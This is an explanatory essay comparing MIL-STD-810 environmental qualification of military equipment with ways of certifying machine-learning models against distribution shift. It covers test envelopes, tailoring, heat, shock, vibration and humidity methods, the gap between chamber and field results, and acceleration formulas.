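# MIL-STD-810 environmental qualification as a model for certifying AI robustness

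## Test envelopes and distribution shift

MIL-STD-810 is the United States military's standard for testing whether equipment survives the conditions of service: heat, cold, humidity, salt fog, dust, shock, vibration and about twenty others. The Air Force issued the first edition in 1962. The current edition, revision H, dates from 2019 and has a change notice from 2022. Engineers use the standard to find the range of conditions in which a radio, laptop or missile component keeps working. That range is the item's *envelope*, and each condition it limits, such as temperature, is an *axis*.

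Artificial intelligence has a comparable problem with its inputs. Developers fit a machine learning model to examples instead of writing out rules, and the model tends to work well on inputs that resemble those examples and less well on others. An image classifier trained on clear daylight photographs may fail in fog. Buyers and regulators want to know how far conditions can depart from the training examples before performance drops below what they need, and they want someone to vouch for the answer. Environmental engineers have handled the same kind of question for more than sixty years, so AI certifiers might be able to borrow their scheme.

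### Four parts of a test scheme

To test a rugged laptop in a heat chamber, testers need a *method*, which covers how fast to heat the air, where to put the sensors and how long to wait for the temperature to settle. They also need a *severity*, meaning how strongly the test applies the condition (say, 49 °C), and a *pass criterion*, for instance that the laptop starts and its screen stays readable. Somebody also has to vouch for the result, whether the maker, a hired laboratory or a public authority. A scheme can fix any of these and leave the rest open.

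MIL-STD-810, the Department of Defense's *Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests*, fixes the test methods but imposes no design or test specifications. Engineers choose the severities by *tailoring* them to the conditions a particular item will meet in service, and they take the pass criterion from the item's own requirements. No official body certifies products against the standard. DO-160, a civil standard for airborne equipment, also sets minimum test conditions in categories. Public machine-learning benchmarks fix both method and severity, because everyone runs the same test images, but they usually produce only a ranking, with no passing score and nobody to certify the results.

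Pass criteria deserve more attention than machine-learning developers usually give them. It is fairly obvious when a laptop has failed a heat test, but someone has to decide which of a classifier's errors matter, and how much. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers still largely test properties of the model alone and neglect requirements that come from the surrounding system, including robustness. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of an imaginary detector for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only a high chance of detecting an attack, training will penalize missed attacks so heavily that false alarms multiply, possibly until troops cannot use the device. A requirement such as "detects targets as well as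 humans" is little better, because it could refer to the best human or the average one.

*Qualification* and *certification* are easily confused. Qualifying a design means showing by test that it meets its requirements over the envelope, which the maker's own engineers can do. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that the design meets a requirement. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, calls issuing such a statement after a review *attestation*, and notes that the statement does not by itself give any legal guarantee. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) reproduces the ISO/IEC 17000 definition of certification as attestation by a third party.

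In aviation, a laboratory qualifies a radio, and an aviation authority certifies the aircraft that carries it. SAE's *Equivalence of Equipment Environmental Qualification Standards for Civil and Military Aircraft Equipment* covers how results under MIL-STD-810 and DO-160 can count towards that certification. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, teams testing AI likewise supply evidence, and other authorities decide on safety, cybersecurity and airworthiness. Where no authority reviews the tests, the buyer has to check them. A laptop advertised as "MIL-STD-810 compliant" may have passed only a few tests in its maker's own laboratory, with the maker choosing the tests and their severities.

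### Distribution shift

Developers treat their examples as draws from a probability distribution p(x, y), where x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the right answer to it. They train the model on most of the examples and test it on the rest. The score is a fair estimate of performance in use only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. An input unlike those in the training data is *out-of-distribution*.

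*A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2023) classifies shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

- **Covariate shift**: the inputs change, while the rule that links input to answer, p(y | x), stays the same. A phone app learned to name birds from summer photographs, and its owner uses it in the snow. A robin is still a robin, but the pictures look different.
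- **Label shift**, or prior probability shift: the proportions of the answers, p(y), change. During a flu epidemic a symptom checker meets far more flu than it did in training, though flu itself looks the same as ever.
- **Concept shift**: the rule itself changes. A shop's software sorts coats into fashionable and unfashionable, and two years later the same photograph of the same coat needs the opposite answer.

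Bayram and Ahmed use the term "concept drift" only when the inputs and the rule both change, while many other researchers require only that the rule changes.

Covariate shift most resembles a heat test. The laptop has the same job at 49 °C as at 20 °C, but the heat makes the job harder. Label shift is less like heat because it can raise the error rate without making any single input harder. Suppose the symptom checker gets 10% of flu cases and 2% of colds wrong. When flu makes up 5% of patients, the overall error rate is 2.4%, and when it makes up 40%, the rate is 5.2%. Concept shift has no counterpart in the test chamber. The right answer changes even though the input may stay the same, so limiting the inputs cannot prevent it.

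Even plain covariate shift varies widely in its effects, and in Bayram and Ahmed's experiments the size of a shift was not enough to predict the damage. They trained several common classifiers on 20,000 artificial data points and tested them on points from a distribution they had moved, stretched or rotated, leaving the underlying rule unchanged. In two dimensions, the most robust method, random forests, lost between 0.1% and 2.08% of its performance. In four dimensions, the losses exceeded 25% in most cases. The number of dimensions may not be the cause, because the two sets of experiments also used different rules and different shifts. Bayram and Ahmed attribute most of the effect to the complexity of the rule.

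### What a certificate would claim

Let E stand for the envelope, the set of all conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and e for a single condition in it, such as fog at dusk with 100 metres' visibility. A useful certificate would then make this claim:

> For every e in E, the error rate under e is at most r, with confidence 1 − δ.

Here r is the pass criterion, the highest error rate the buyer will accept, and δ (delta) is the maximum chance of certifying a system whose true error rate exceeds r somewhere in E. With r at 1% and δ at 5%, one simple test is to draw inputs at random under condition e and pass the system only if it makes no errors. This takes 299 inputs, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

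An average test score is a much weaker claim than an envelope claim. A traffic-sign classifier might misread 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones. If a tenth of the test images are foggy, its average error rate is 2.9%, and a buyer who requires an error rate of at most 3% will accept it. The envelope claim with r at 3% is false, because the classifier's error rate in fog is 20%. If the classifier is then used in a valley where half the days are foggy, its average error rate rises to 10.5%.

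Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, object to averages on similar grounds. Software engineers have stress-tested programs for decades, looking for rare, damaging cases. Machine-learning researchers, even those who study distribution shift, mostly estimate how likely errors are on a reference dataset, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues think this habit discourages them from looking further.

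Averaging scores for several properties can hide a weakness in one of them. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) scored more than 500 models on five properties, including accuracy on familiar data and robustness to distribution shift, and took the mean. A model with poor robustness can therefore still get a good overall score if its accuracy on familiar data is high. The paper found that the five properties were largely independent of one another, which is a reason to report them separately.

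The envelope claim still involves an average over all the inputs that can arise under e, so what it guarantees depends on how finely the certifier divides the conditions. If "fog" is a single condition, a system could fail on every cyclist in fog and still pass, provided cyclists are rare. Finer division requires more tests. Five axes with ten levels each give 100,000 combinations, and at 299 inputs per combination the total is about 30 million. Environmental engineers also don't test a radio at every combination of temperature and vibration, but test a few and reason about the rest.

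Developers of driverless cars call a written envelope an *operational design domain* (ODD). It lists the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, with limits on attributes such as road type, top speed, time of day and weather. Narrowing these conditions is one way to make a system safer. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives the example of keeping autonomous vehicles in sunny, dry regions and out of snowy ones. An ODD specifies E in the claim above, but not r or δ.

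### Why the analogy attracts, and what it needs

The appeal is partly practical, since the organisations that would run such a scheme already do both environmental and AI testing. LNE, the French national testing laboratory, evaluates AI systems and also runs climatic chambers, salt-spray tests and vibration rigs. agrifoodTEF's *LE.IA Action* describes an LNE platform with a climate chamber for checking that a robot works at different temperatures. The chamber tests the robot's motors and electronics but reveals little about whether its vision software will recognise an unfamiliar weed. For autonomous systems in open surroundings, LNE describes the number of configurations as almost infinite and uses simulation.

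Test envelopes are also appealing because they are short and buyers can compare them with their own operating conditions. Tailoring the tests to each use suits AI, which people use in many different ways.

No published proposal appears to carry MIL-STD-810 over to AI in full, but there are partial borrowings. *On Extending the Automatic Test Markup Language (ATML) for Machine Learning* (2024) is an attempt to record machine-learning tests in a data format designed for automatic test equipment, which would carry over hardware testing's record-keeping but not its envelopes. Under a US Army contract on armaments, Thengvall and Petty set out to develop measures for certifying and qualifying training data and models. Lohn comes nearest, suggesting a new class of safety integrity levels (graded reliability requirements) for out-of-distribution inputs. Certifiers would sort inputs into bands from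 "in-distribution" to "very far" out, estimate how often each band will occur, and set an acceptable failure rate for each. However, his bands measure distance from the training data, whereas MIL-STD-810 uses named conditions such as heat and dust. An operator can check the temperature with a thermometer, but would find it much harder to tell on the spot that an input is "somewhat" out-of-distribution.

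Whether the full scheme could transfer to AI depends on whether the inputs of AI systems share the properties of heat and vibration that make an envelope test informative. Temperature has a scale, and a chamber can reproduce any point on it. Climate records give a fair idea of the range an item will meet, whereas *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021), guidance for military evaluators, warns that the range of possible inputs to a model may not be fully known. The laptop in the field is also built to the same design as the one in the chamber, but developers retrain models often, and each time someone must judge whether the old results still hold.

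Smoothness is probably the most important property, because it lets engineers use results from tested points to predict behaviour at untested ones. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the behaviour of a physical system generally changes smoothly and rather slowly inside its envelope, and engineers know where to expect exceptions, such as the abrupt changes in an aircraft's performance near the speed of sound. But many machine-learning models respond to a tiny change in input with a completely different output. Failures can then occur intermittently throughout the envelope instead of at its edges, and in most cases no theory predicts where. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and having testers search for failures between the points of an ordinary test plan.

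Lohn tested five standard image classifiers on a thousand photographs degraded in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and patches covering part of the picture, each at ten strengths. Accuracy mostly declined gradually as the strength increased, but some declines were sudden, and the models differed in which degradations reduced their accuracy most.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Each point on Lohn's curves is an average over a thousand images, and an average can change smoothly even while the model's answers on individual images flip back and forth. The guidebook's warning is about those individual answers. The envelope claim is about error rates, so a smooth average is enough to support it between two tested strengths of blur, provided the certificate names "blur" as the condition. It doesn't support the claim for a buyer concerned with one kind of object in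 one kind of light, because the average also covers images that don't matter to that buyer.

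## How equipment is qualified under MIL-STD-810

Engineers qualifying equipment under MIL-STD-810 do much of their work before testing begins. They work out what conditions the item will face from manufacture to disposal and derive the tests from them, a process called tailoring. The 1962 edition covered tailoring in one sentence. Revision D added a section on it in 1983, and revision F added a 54-page Part One in 2000. The Department of Defense's current text, revision H, runs to 1,107 pages and had not been replaced by August 2026. Its Part One still covers tailoring, Part Two contains the test methods and Part Three describes the world's climates.

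### From life cycle to test plan

Suppose an army is buying a 4 kg radio that soldiers will carry on their backs and also mount in vehicles. The army's programme office and the manufacturer would prepare five documents, which appear in the standard as Tasks 402 to 406. (Task 401 is a management plan for the whole effort.)

They begin with Task 402, the *life cycle environmental profile*, which lists the stages of the radio's life from factory to disposal, with the conditions at each stage, how long they last and how often they recur. The radio might spend three weeks in a steel container on a dock in the Persian Gulf, travel 50 km in a trailer, fall off a tailgate a few times and sit through many afternoons in a closed vehicle parked in the sun. It will be off for most of this time, but storage and transport can still be the harshest part of its life because a closed container in the sun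 gets much hotter than the air outside.

Climate tables give the air temperature on the dock, but not the temperature behind the dashboard of a particular vehicle. Task 403, the *operational environment documentation*, covers such missing data. Engineers look for existing measurements from similar vehicles. If they find none, they plan their own measurements, park the vehicle in the sun with sensors on board, and write up the results.

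In Task 404, the *environmental issues and criteria list*, the engineers turn these conditions into design and test requirements, with a reason for each. The container on the dock might lead to a requirement that the radio survive storage at 71 °C, and the parked vehicle to a requirement that it start working soon after a soldier opens the door. The engineers can also leave out tests, such as the gunfire-shock test for this radio, which will never sit beside an aircraft's cannon.

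Task 405 is the *detailed environmental test plan*, the laboratory's instructions. In it, the engineers specify the methods and severities, how to pack or mount the radio, where to attach the sensors and what counts as a failure. They also choose the order of the tests. One approach is to start with the least damaging test, so that the radio lasts long enough to yield results from all of them. Another is to order the tests so that damage from one is likely to show up in the next. For instance, a seal hardened by heat may leak when the laboratory lowers the air pressure.

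The laboratory records what happened during testing, including any departures from the plan, in the *environmental test report* (Task 406). With all five documents, a buyer can trace a test temperature to a particular stage in the radio's life and judge whether that temperature is realistic.

### The high-temperature test

For heat, the laboratory follows the Department of Defense's *Method 501.7 High Temperature*. Heat can jam parts made of different materials, because they expand by different amounts. It also thins lubricants, permanently deforms gaskets and changes the values of resistors. The test temperatures normally come from two climatic categories, each with a table of hourly values for a typical day.

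| Climatic category | Outdoor air over the day | Air around stored or transported equipment | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot dry (A1) | 32 to 49 °C | 33 to 71 °C | Sahara, south-west and south central Asia, south-western US, parts of Australia, north-western Mexico |
| Basic hot (A2) | 30 to 43 °C | 30 to 63 °C | Wide areas around the hot dry zones, and places such as southern Spain |

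The third column is higher because the sun heats containers and other enclosures, and the air inside them. In the hot dry category, outdoor air peaks at 4 p.m., while the air around stored equipment reaches its peak of 71 °C at 3 p.m. Behind the glass of a cockpit or a vehicle cabin, temperatures can reach 85 °C.

Testers first inspect the radio and operate it at room temperature to get a baseline. They then run one or more of three procedures, depending on the test plan.

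The *storage* procedure shows whether heat damages the radio while it is off. Testers put the radio in the chamber as it would be stored, such as in its transit case, and run the daily cycle at least seven times. After it returns to room temperature, they switch it on and compare its performance with the baseline.

To find out whether the radio works while hot, testers use the *operation* procedure. The minimum is three daily cycles, normally enough for the radio to reach its maximum temperature. The radio warms more slowly than the air in the chamber, so it may peak later, and testers operate it at its own peak. They include the modes that use the most power and so produce the most heat, which for a radio are long transmissions. Testers may replace the daily cycle with a constant temperature only if the radio will sit close to something hot, such as an engine, or if they need to verify that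 it works at one specified temperature. In that case they wait at least two hours after its temperature settles, so that internal parts without sensors can settle too.

The third procedure, *tactical-standby to operational*, suits the radio in the parked vehicle. With the radio switched off, testers heat it to the highest temperature it will meet in that state and keep it there for two hours after its temperature stabilizes. They then cool the chamber to the highest operating temperature, at 2 °C per minute or faster, and switch the radio on immediately. Cooling the chamber from 71 °C to 49 °C takes at most 11 minutes, so the inside of the radio may still be much hotter than the air around it. The testers record how long the radio takes to start working.

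Several rules keep results from different laboratories comparable. Unless the plan gives a reason to do otherwise, testers change the chamber's temperature by no more than 3 °C per minute, because a faster change would test thermal shock. They keep the air speed around the radio at or below 1.7 metres per second, since a strong draught would change how heat flows into the radio. If opening the chamber door shifts the temperature by more than 2 °C, they let it settle again before continuing. During the operation procedure, they also do this if a check takes longer than 15 minutes. They usually leave humidity uncontrolled, because Method 507 tests damp heat separately.

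The standard also covers tests that go wrong. If the chamber breaks down and cools, testers resume from the last complete cycle. If it overheats and they find that the radio was damaged, they should preferably start again with a new one, because the overheating might have caused any later failure. If the radio itself fails, testers can replace or repair it, but either way they go back to step one, so a repaired radio must repeat the cycles it had already survived. Developers who patch a machine-learning model after a failed test also have to decide whether to repeat the tests it had already passed.

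Testers compare the results with the radio's own specification, because Method 501.7 contains no general definition of failure. The buyers may have written that specification to allow some loss of performance at the extremes. For example, they might accept a drop in transmitting power from 5 watts to 4 at 49 °C, but not a blank screen. The same radio could fail the test under a stricter specification.

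### Where 49 °C comes from

Climatologists derive the 49 °C figure by taking the hottest location in the hottest month of an average year and finding the temperature that the air reaches or exceeds in only 1% of the hours. A 31-day month has 744 hours, so the air is that hot for about seven and a half of them. A radio could be exposed to much hotter air, since the highest air temperature on record is 56.7 °C, measured in Death Valley in 1913.

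The storage procedure's minimum of seven cycles follows from the same rule. The chamber stays at peak temperature for about an hour in each daily cycle, so seven cycles give the radio roughly as many hours at the peak as it would get in that month. Engineers add more cycles if the radio's materials are especially sensitive to heat or if it will be stored for a long time.

Buyers of a radio that works up to 49 °C therefore accept that it may fail for a few hours a year in the hottest places on Earth. The 1% threshold is a policy choice, and military planners relax it where meeting it would cost too much. They use −51 °C for severe cold, although the air in the coldest inhabited regions is at least that cold for about 20% of the hours in the worst month. A 1% value would be about −61 °C.

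The derivation depends on a long climate record. To set a limit on fog in the same way, an AI certifier would need a scale for fog, years of measurements from the places where the system will work, and agreement on how rare a condition must be before the system is allowed to fail in it. Weather stations record visibility, but there is no comparable public record for many other ways inputs vary, such as the age of a camera or a user's choice of words.

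### Shock and vibration

Method 516.8, for shock, has eight procedures, from rough handling on a repair bench to catapult launches from a ship. Trenton Systems, a maker of rugged computers, describes the functional-shock procedure as applying jolts like those of normal service and looking for damage that affects operation. The radio's buyers will probably care most about the transit drop, which represents falls that might happen any time after an item leaves its manufacturer, according to DES's *MIL-STD 810, Method 516, Shock Testing Procedure IV*, a test laboratory's guide to revision G. JOTP-011's *Environmental Test Descriptions* (2014), a US military procedure for munitions, includes drop heights adapted from Method 516. An item that weighs less than 45 kg and is under 91 cm long is dropped 26 times from 122 cm, once onto each of its 6 faces, 12 edges and 8 corners. It hits the floor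 at about 4.9 metres per second. Items over 450 kg are too heavy to lift by hand and fall only 46 cm. Laboratories may divide the 26 drops among up to five units, so no single radio has to survive them all. After the last drop, they typically inspect the item and check that it works.

For vibration tests under Method 514.8, testers bolt the radio to a shaker and reproduce the motion of a particular vehicle, usually along one axis at a time. The motion is random but follows a profile that sets the strength of the vibration at each frequency. DES's *MIL-STD-810*, also on revision G, describes the profile for a two-wheeled trailer, in which 32 minutes per axis represent 51.5 km of travel. The radio's 50 km trip would therefore take about an hour and a half of shaking over three axes, and the time would increase in proportion to the distance. JOTP-011 also bases the length of the test on the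 distance that munitions will travel by road. If they may travel either in or out of their container, testers split the time equally between the two. Engineers can also shorten a test by shaking harder. A common rule is that fatigue damage builds up with the 7.5th power of the vibration level, so a level 10% higher does the same damage in about half the time. This rule is based on decades of research on how metal cracks, and machine learning has no established counterpart that would let testers replace a long run of mild fog with a short run of dense fog.

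### What the standard fixes and what it leaves open

The Department of Defense leaves test specifications to each programme. In the case of the heat test, responsibility divides as follows.

| Part of the test | Set in Method 501.7 | Chosen for each item |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The steps of the three procedures | Whether to test for heat at all, and which procedures to run |
| Temperature | Daily cycles for two climates, and the rate of heating | The climate, or a level measured in the actual vehicle |
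| Duration | At least seven cycles for storage and three for operation | Extra cycles |
| Set-up | Limits on air speed and on disturbances | Packaging, operating mode and nearby sources of heat |
| Result | What to measure and record | What counts as a failure |
| Sample | Nothing | The number of units |

Some of the entries in the middle column are defaults that engineers can change if they have a reason. Engineers may extend a procedure to match the life cycle environmental profile, but they may not reduce its basic requirements. Only Method 528, which covers shipboard equipment, is mandatory, and users of the standard should not apply the methods indiscriminately. A programme office that ordered every test at its highest severity would get a radio heavier and more expensive than soldiers need, and if it copied the tests from an office radio, the radio would break in the field.

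The last row of the table is important for AI. A laboratory may run the heat test on a single radio. By the reasoning that led to 299 inputs in the previous section, one pass shows with 95% confidence only that at most 95% of such radios would fail. Engineers still rely on one or a few units because they know how heat affects metal and plastic, and because radios built to the same design respond to heat in much the same way. Copies of an AI model are identical, so testing a second copy adds nothing. But the inputs under any one condition differ from each other, so testers have to sample many of them.

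Tailoring also makes products hard to compare. If one manufacturer bases its radio's heat tests on the Sahara and another on southern Spain, both can follow the standard and both radios can pass, but the results don't show which radio tolerates more heat. This is a minor drawback for a military buyer, who helps write the test plan, but a more serious one for someone who buys off the shelf and has only the results.

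### Named levels in DO-160 and IP codes

Civil aircraft equipment is easier to compare, because DO-160, from the US standards body RTCA, has named categories. Equipment in temperature category A1 is for a pressurised, temperature-controlled part of an aircraft and must work from −15 °C to +55 °C. Category D2 is for equipment outside the controlled areas of aircraft that fly as high as 50,000 feet, and its range is −55 °C to +70 °C. Vibration, humidity and other conditions have their own categories. The manufacturer lists the category for each on a qualification form and enters an X for any test it did not perform, so an aircraft builder can see the gaps in the testing.

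The IP codes on phones and outdoor lights are simpler still. They come from IEC 60529, a standard for how well an enclosure keeps out solids and water. In IP67, the 6 means that the enclosure is dust-tight, and the 7 means that it withstands half an hour under a metre of water. An X in place of a digit means that the maker states no rating for that hazard. The water levels are cumulative only up to 6. Levels 5 and 6 cover water jets, so a phone rated only IPX7 may survive a fall into a pond but leak under a strong jet from a hose.

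Named levels work well when many products face the same few conditions. Aircraft have a limited number of places to install equipment, and water gets into most enclosures in similar ways. A soldier's radio, a missile and a field hospital's refrigerator have much less in common, so MIL-STD-810 leaves the levels open. Fixed levels can also be wrong for a particular use. A correctly tested sensor for a desert vehicle might pass at 55 °C and still fail at the 71 °C it encounters on a summer afternoon.

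### What "MIL-STD-810 compliant" means

The label "MIL-STD-810 compliant", or "military grade", can cover very different tests. For example, one radio might go through the storage procedure for the basic hot climate, sitting switched off for a week in air that reaches 63 °C each day, and work once it has cooled down. Another might transmit at 49 °C and also start up within minutes of a soak at 71 °C. Both makers could truthfully advertise that their radio passed Method 501.7 of MIL-STD-810H, although the first radio was never switched on in the heat.

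A buyer needs three facts to make sense of the claim.

1. **Which methods did the testers use?** The answer should include the procedure and the revision of the standard, since "shock" could mean a bump on a workbench or a drop of more than a metre.
2. **What were the limits?** These are the temperatures, durations and drop heights, together with the performance that the product had to keep. A phone that still makes calls with a cracked screen has passed if its maker's criterion was making calls.
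3. **Who did the testing?** A manufacturer's own laboratory can do it properly, but it has an interest in the result. With an outside laboratory, the buyer can ask for the test report and check whether the units came from normal production and how many there were.

Accreditation only partly answers the third question. A laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, has shown that it can carry out particular tests competently. Accreditation does not show that those tests were severe, and the laboratory may have had no say in how severe they were.

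Someone told that an AI model is "robust" likewise doesn't know what kinds of change its developers tested, how strong the changes were, how much loss of accuracy the developers would accept, or whether anyone outside the company ran the tests.

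## Humidity testing and the gap between chamber and field

A buyer who has read a radio's full test report may still wonder how well the tests predict its life in a jungle. MIL-STD-810's approach to humidity testing has changed several times since 1962. Herbert Egbert, who worked on revisions D and E and coordinated revision F for the three services, later explained why in a history of the standard. *Treatise Helps Users Interpret and Apply MIL-STD-810* (Journal of the IEST, 2005) summarises that history, including its account of Method 507, the humidity test.

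### Method 507 since 1962

The original test ran for ten days at 95% relative humidity. Each day, the laboratory heated the chamber to 71 °C over two hours, held it there for six and let it cool over the next sixteen. Air that hot and damp contains about five times as much water vapour as the most humid outdoor air on record, measured at Dhahran on the Persian Gulf in 2003.

*Environmental Testing Standardization via MIL-STD-810* (Junker, 1962) describes how the Air Force took many of the first edition's tests from five older specifications, assuming that their data were essentially correct. This assumption proved false in many cases. The Air Force sent out more than 200 copies of a draft and got 111 replies, many of which listed engineering weaknesses in the inherited tests. Its engineers eventually changed every one of those tests. They based some of the final stress levels on measurements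 and reached others empirically.

Early humidity tests went beyond natural conditions partly because their designers cared more about reproducing the effects of damp, such as corrosion and swelling, than about reproducing the weather. They accepted a test as representative if the damage in the chamber matched the damage in the field. This let them replace months in the tropics with ten days in a laboratory.

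Revision B (1967) satisfied the Army, Navy and Air Force by including five humidity procedures, four of which used unrealistic conditions. In revision C (1975), the services compromised on 65 °C instead of 71 °C for one of the five procedures. Users increasingly complained that the tests drove up costs, because manufacturers were designing equipment to pass the test rather than to survive the real environment. A manufacturer might pay for a sealant that withstands wet heat at 65 °C but ignore mould. Machine-learning developers can make the same mistake by tuning a model to a benchmark.

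MIL-STD-810D (1983) added five humidity cycles based on natural climates. The rainy season in the tropics lasts about six months, so reproducing a year's exposure would have taken six months in the chamber. Users were expected to refuse a test that long, so the durations were cut to a guess at what they would accept. The standard also included shorter "quick look" durations so that a laboratory could stop early if the equipment had already failed, but some users ran only the quick look.

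The shortened natural cycles turned out to put too little stress on equipment. People also began to question the source of the numbers for the *induced* cycles, which represent conditions that equipment or its surroundings create, such as the air in a closed container in the sun. Revision F (2000) dropped both kinds and kept only the *aggravated* cycle, which is deliberately harsher than nature.

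Revision G (2008) brought the natural cycles back. *TWR, Multi-exciter Testing Added to New Revision MIL-STD-810G* (Journal of the IEST, 2009) reports that users had asked for them and that research by the Army Corps of Engineers now provided a basis for the durations. The Corps counted consecutive rainy days for two humid climates and consecutive days with a high dew point for the third. Revision H has the natural and induced cycles in one procedure and the aggravated cycle in another. *MIL-STD-810 Humidity Testing*, a guide from the test laboratory DES, describes the method as a way to reveal potential problems, not to duplicate the complex natural environment.

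Exaggerated and realistic tests therefore measure different things, and users of the standard have often confused them. Hamilton and Plotkin (1978) found the same confusion in the standard itself when they reviewed it for the Army in *Background Study and Selection Criteria Analysis of MIL-STD-810C*, based partly on interviews with about 70 people in government and industry. Four of revision C's five humidity procedures were exaggerated. The fifth peaked at 40.5 °C and represented extreme but real field conditions, yet the accompanying guidance implied that it was exaggerated too. Three of the four exaggerated procedures were so similar that a test planner could not tell which was the most severe.

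### Faults that appeared only in the field

Egbert warned against treating laboratory results as final proof that equipment will survive outdoors. Trials in the Arctic, in deserts and in the tropics had exposed numerous critical problems that laboratory tests had missed. A humidity chamber reproduces warmth and damp but not microbes, insects or animals. Testers also found that a conversion from chamber days to field time that worked for one item might not work for another. Egbert thought passing both laboratory and natural trials gave reasonable confidence in the equipment.

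Some laboratory tests were poor predictors even of the hazard they were named after. Revision C itself stated that the salt fog test did not have the same effect as sea air, and that passing it did not prove resistance to other corrosive conditions. Hamilton and Plotkin concluded that the test was useful only as a quality-control check that a coating was uniform. The dust test was also weak. After equipment failed during long service in the desert, Revision G allowed laboratories to mix dust to match the chemistry of a particular region, including its corrosive salts.

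The Air Force measured the gap between chamber and field for aircraft electronics. Alan Burkhard, an engineer at its Wright Aeronautical Laboratories, presented the results at a 1981 workshop, and the laboratories published them in *Proceedings of the DOD Combined Environment Reliability Test (CERT) Workshop* (1983). On average, temperature, vibration, moisture and altitude caused about 46% of field failures, and another 48% had nothing to do with the environment.

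Burkhard's group compared the mean time between failures in the laboratory and in service for six types of equipment, including radios and navigation units. A ratio of 1 between the two figures means that the laboratory test correctly predicted the field result.

| Laboratory test | Laboratory time between failures ÷ field time (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Older reliability test (MIL-STD-781B) | 4.2 to 16.4 |
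| Temperature, humidity and vibration, standard flight profile | 0.17 to 7.1 |
| Temperature, humidity and vibration, the aircraft's own flight profile | 0.70 to 1.9 |
| As above, plus altitude | 0.94 to 2.2 |

One radio ran for 1,000 hours between failures in the older test, 87 hours in the test modeled on the flights of A-7D attack aircraft, and 44 hours in the aircraft themselves.

MIL-STD-781 is a separate standard for measuring reliability, so the first row is not evidence about MIL-STD-810 itself. The samples were also small, and Burkhard conceded that statistics alone could not distinguish the three newer tests. The field figures include failures that no chamber can produce, such as those caused by maintenance errors. Part of any gap may also come from how people count failures. In an earlier study of a fighter's radar, laboratory and field results agreed closely once the engineers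 defined a failure the way maintenance crews did. Even so, the older test's average overestimate, about eightfold, is too large to dismiss.

### Testing several stresses together

The newer tests in the table applied several stresses at once and varied them in the order they occur in flight. Junker had wanted more tests of this kind in the first edition. Industry engineers preferred to apply one stress at a time, because the chambers were expensive and it was hard to design a meaningful programme when the number of possible combinations soon "exceeds all sensible limits".

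Testing one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when two conditions combine. Thin air carries heat away poorly, so a radio that passes a heat test at sea level and an altitude test at room temperature may still overheat at high altitude in hot conditions. Hamilton and Plotkin noticed that revision C listed poorer cooling among the effects of low pressure but set no extreme temperature for its low-pressure test. Revision C also had two combined tests, one for temperature and altitude and one for temperature, altitude and humidity, but gave no guidance on how they related to the single-condition tests.

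According to Hamilton and Plotkin, equipment that passes a combined test can skip single tests of the same severity. If it fails the combined test, engineers may need the single tests to find out which stress was responsible. Equipment that passes all the single tests should normally still undergo the combined one, because the stresses may interact.

Burkhard's evidence came from Hughes Aircraft, which studied failures from six types of equipment and identified seven kinds that traditional tests had never revealed, although all seven were significant in the field. These failures may have resulted from stresses acting together or in a particular order. Hughes estimated that finding and fixing them during development would have saved enough on maintenance to cover the cost of the testing within two years.

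Some faults disappeared as soon as technicians took the equipment out of the chamber. One navigation unit failed seven times in about 700 hours of combined testing but worked normally on the bench each time, so a technician who checked it only after the test would have passed it. Technicians could generally reproduce the failures by restoring the test conditions.

Vibration tests had a similar gap. Until revision G, the standard covered shaking in only one direction at a time, although a vehicle moves its cargo up and down, sideways and forwards at once. Laboratories had used several shakers together on small items, but according to the Journal of the IEST, they could not do so reliably on heavy items until a few years before 2008. Method 527, added in revision G, shakes an item in several directions at once and suits long, slender equipment and loads too heavy for one shaker.

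### Why chamber tests are informative

Chamber tests work, as far as they do, because engineers know how heat, damp and vibration cause damage. Metals corrode, seals harden and solder joints crack. Within limits, more stress speeds up each process, and for several of them engineers have formulas that convert a short, harsh exposure into an equivalent longer, milder one.

For chemical reactions the usual formula is the Arrhenius law:

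> speed-up = exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Eₐ is the *activation energy*, the energy barrier the reaction must overcome. The constant k is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin. Suppose the activation energy is 0.7 eV, a common assumption for electronics, and the equipment is used at 40 °C (313 K) and tested at 71 °C (344 K). Then Eₐ/k is about 8,120, 1/313 − 1/344 is about 0.000288, and their product is 2.34. The speed-up is e^2.34, or about 10, so a day in the chamber does as much damage as about ten days in use.

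The 1962 humidity cycle kept equipment at 71 °C for a total of 60 hours. By this calculation, that is equivalent to about 26 days at 40 °C at the same humidity. A test can therefore be hotter than any real climate and still be equivalent to less than one rainy season.

The speed-up depends heavily on the activation energy. It is about fivefold at 0.5 eV and about twentyfold at 0.9 eV. Activation energy varies between materials, which helps explain why Egbert's colleagues could not find one conversion from chamber to field that worked for every item. The law also applies only if the same reaction occurs at both temperatures. If a plastic clip softens at 60 °C, it will fail at 71 °C by a process that does not occur at 40 °C, and the maker may pay for a stronger clip that no user needs.

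Peck's model extends the Arrhenius law to damp heat by multiplying the speed-up from temperature by the ratio of test humidity to field humidity, raised to a power that is often about 3. Aldridge (2017), in *Characterizing the Natural Temperature and Humidity Environment Severity*, applied the model to climate records from 68 places, using values for the corrosion of aluminium. A common industrial test of 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity was equivalent to about ten years in a hot, moist climate such as Singapore's. At 95 °C and 95% humidity, 1,000 hours was equivalent to 25 years.

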